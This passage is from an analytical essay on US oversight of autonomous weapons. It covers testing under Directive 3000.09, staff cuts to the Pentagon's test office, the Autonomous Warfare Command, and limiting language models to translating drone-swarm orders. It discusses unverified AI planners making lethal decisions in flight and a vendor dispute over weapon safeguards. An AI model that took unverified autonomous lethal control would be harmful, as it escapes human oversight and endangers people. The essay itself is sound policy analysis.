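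Verification is only one cause of delay. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, described a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China, and expected it to hasten decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough. The program, Replicator, later missed an important delivery target. Defense One's account describes bureaucratic obstacles to buying drones and a shortage of people to fly them, and a government can remove purchasing obstacles without shortening tests.

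### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The fourth premise is the easiest to check against the record, at least in the United States. The main American rules, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, along with realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. These steps must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input.

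The directive does not require mathematical proof or set a numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence", so a learned policy or a language model could in principle qualify through testing. But it also calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and understand, a standard that is harder for a large neural network to meet than for a tree.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. If developers later change its algorithms so much that it falls outside the approved design, it needs both approvals again. A vendor that swaps one language model for another could trigger this rule, depending on what officials count as a substantial difference.

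The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected from the senior approvals, as well as some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or deployed vehicles. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so the search mission's planner falls outside it, even if a missile strikes the jammer minutes after the drones report its position. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

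The directive's text did not change in 2025. That year's defense legislation slightly increased oversight by adding a provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the provision as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new version.

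Trump's memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for them. Small Wars Journal observes that the memorandum keeps human accountability but drops its predecessor's layered reviews before deployment. Until a revised directive appears, the evidence shows only that the White House wants faster fielding, not that the formal testing standard for autonomous weapons has fallen.

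### The Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon has less capacity to apply the standard than it did. Under the directive, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation helps set standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, add up to 45 posts in January 2026. The air warfare unit had six posts, down from 14 before the order.

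The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. That works out to 2.1 programs per post before the staff cut and 3.8 after the partial recovery. Defense News reports that some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. It also reports that staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is necessary for testing drones under jamming.

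The office gives fast-track programs the least attention. It oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs in the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, which bypasses many traditional purchasing steps. Its staff warned auditors that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing "regardless of acquisition pathway", but that requirement is harder to enforce when few independent testers can check compliance.

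Outsiders have also lost information. In an August 2026 letter, lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website (U.S. Senate, 2026). A public record of tests could reassure a rival that the United States still verifies its weapons, which would make verification more attractive to the rival in the middle row of the game above.

None of this proves that competition caused the cuts, which affected the testing of all kinds of weapons, not only drones. In his order, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant and nonessential, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, and he expected to save money. But he also thought the office slowed fielding, which is the motive the fourth premise predicts. The auditors found a higher risk of undocumented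 shortcomings but did not identify a fielded weapon that had failed because of the cuts.

In June 2026, a Senate committee pushed back by approving a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria and create a database of failures and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would have the same testing office make sure that weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and it was uncertain whether the Senate language would pass.

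### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The command should reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission includes rapidly building cost-effective uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to destroy the drones than the United States spends to field them.

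Speed is part of the command's purpose, and the people planning it want special purchasing powers. According to their memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense argues that the command exists to avoid oversight. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) also reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Battlefields have the jamming and hostile behavior that simulators omit, but a planner's first serious failure there could kill people.

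The command could also make verification easier. If one headquarters buys planners for every service, it can require the same specifications, recall tests and failure records from every vendor. Whether it will depends on rules that the people planning the command have yet to write. Its emphasis on cheap drones may also discourage large onboard models, since the military is unlikely to put an expensive computer on a drone it expects to lose.

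### A language interface or a language model in charge

The orchestrator contest is a request for an interface, which does not require a language-model planner. Donovan wanted troops to give orders in plain language, not by "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". A language model can translate an order into a behavior tree, which engineers check and fixed code then carries out, so the model decides nothing in flight.

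One sample order from the contest's guidance tells vehicles to hold position, save battery power and wait for new tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A translator could turn most of this into two branches of a tree. But a hovering drone can't save much battery power while holding its position, and the order doesn't specify what to do once the threat crosses the line. A translator that works before launch can refer both problems to the commander, while a model that decides in flight will resolve them itself, perhaps at the moment the threat arrives.

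Other parts of the contest require more than translation. Later phases cover finding targets and eventually engaging them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The software must also work when communications drop out, and Breaking Defense expects that it will have to revise its plans without stopping to ask for instructions. A tree with branches for foreseen events could handle some of this. The rest requires a planner that makes new decisions, but that planner could be a scripted optimizer or a learned policy instead of a language model.

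The companies involved have set different limits on their work. OpenAI took part through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. Its technology was not to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. SpaceX and xAI reportedly worked together on the whole project. Google withdrew from the contest, which shows that a large company can decline such work, but on its own is weak evidence about how safe a Google planner would have been. BAE is marketing a planner in which deterministic code governs every proposed action.

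Some buyers also favor a narrow role for generative AI. The Decoder reports that several defense officials told Bloomberg it should translate commands and not control how drones behave. In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge experiment on January 8, 2026, one leader drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks. The company that coordinated the drones told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software.

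Other Pentagon decisions point toward fewer limits. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute is about both who sets the limits and how much freedom a planner should have. It means that a supplier's policy is not a dependable substitute for a military requirement.

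Limiting the language model to translation adds a third option to the game between countries A and B. Suppose c is 3 and B has already fielded an unverified planner. A scores −6 if it waits and −3 if it fields one too. If A instead fields a checked tree with a language interface, with an expected loss from failures of 0.5, it scores better than −3 as long as it stays less than 2.5 points behind. The tree therefore has to close more than 58% of the 6-point gap. It might close the whole gap on missions with few surprises or heavy jamming, but it might not on missions where the situation keeps changing in ways nobody foresaw, which is where the pressure to field an unverified planner is greatest.
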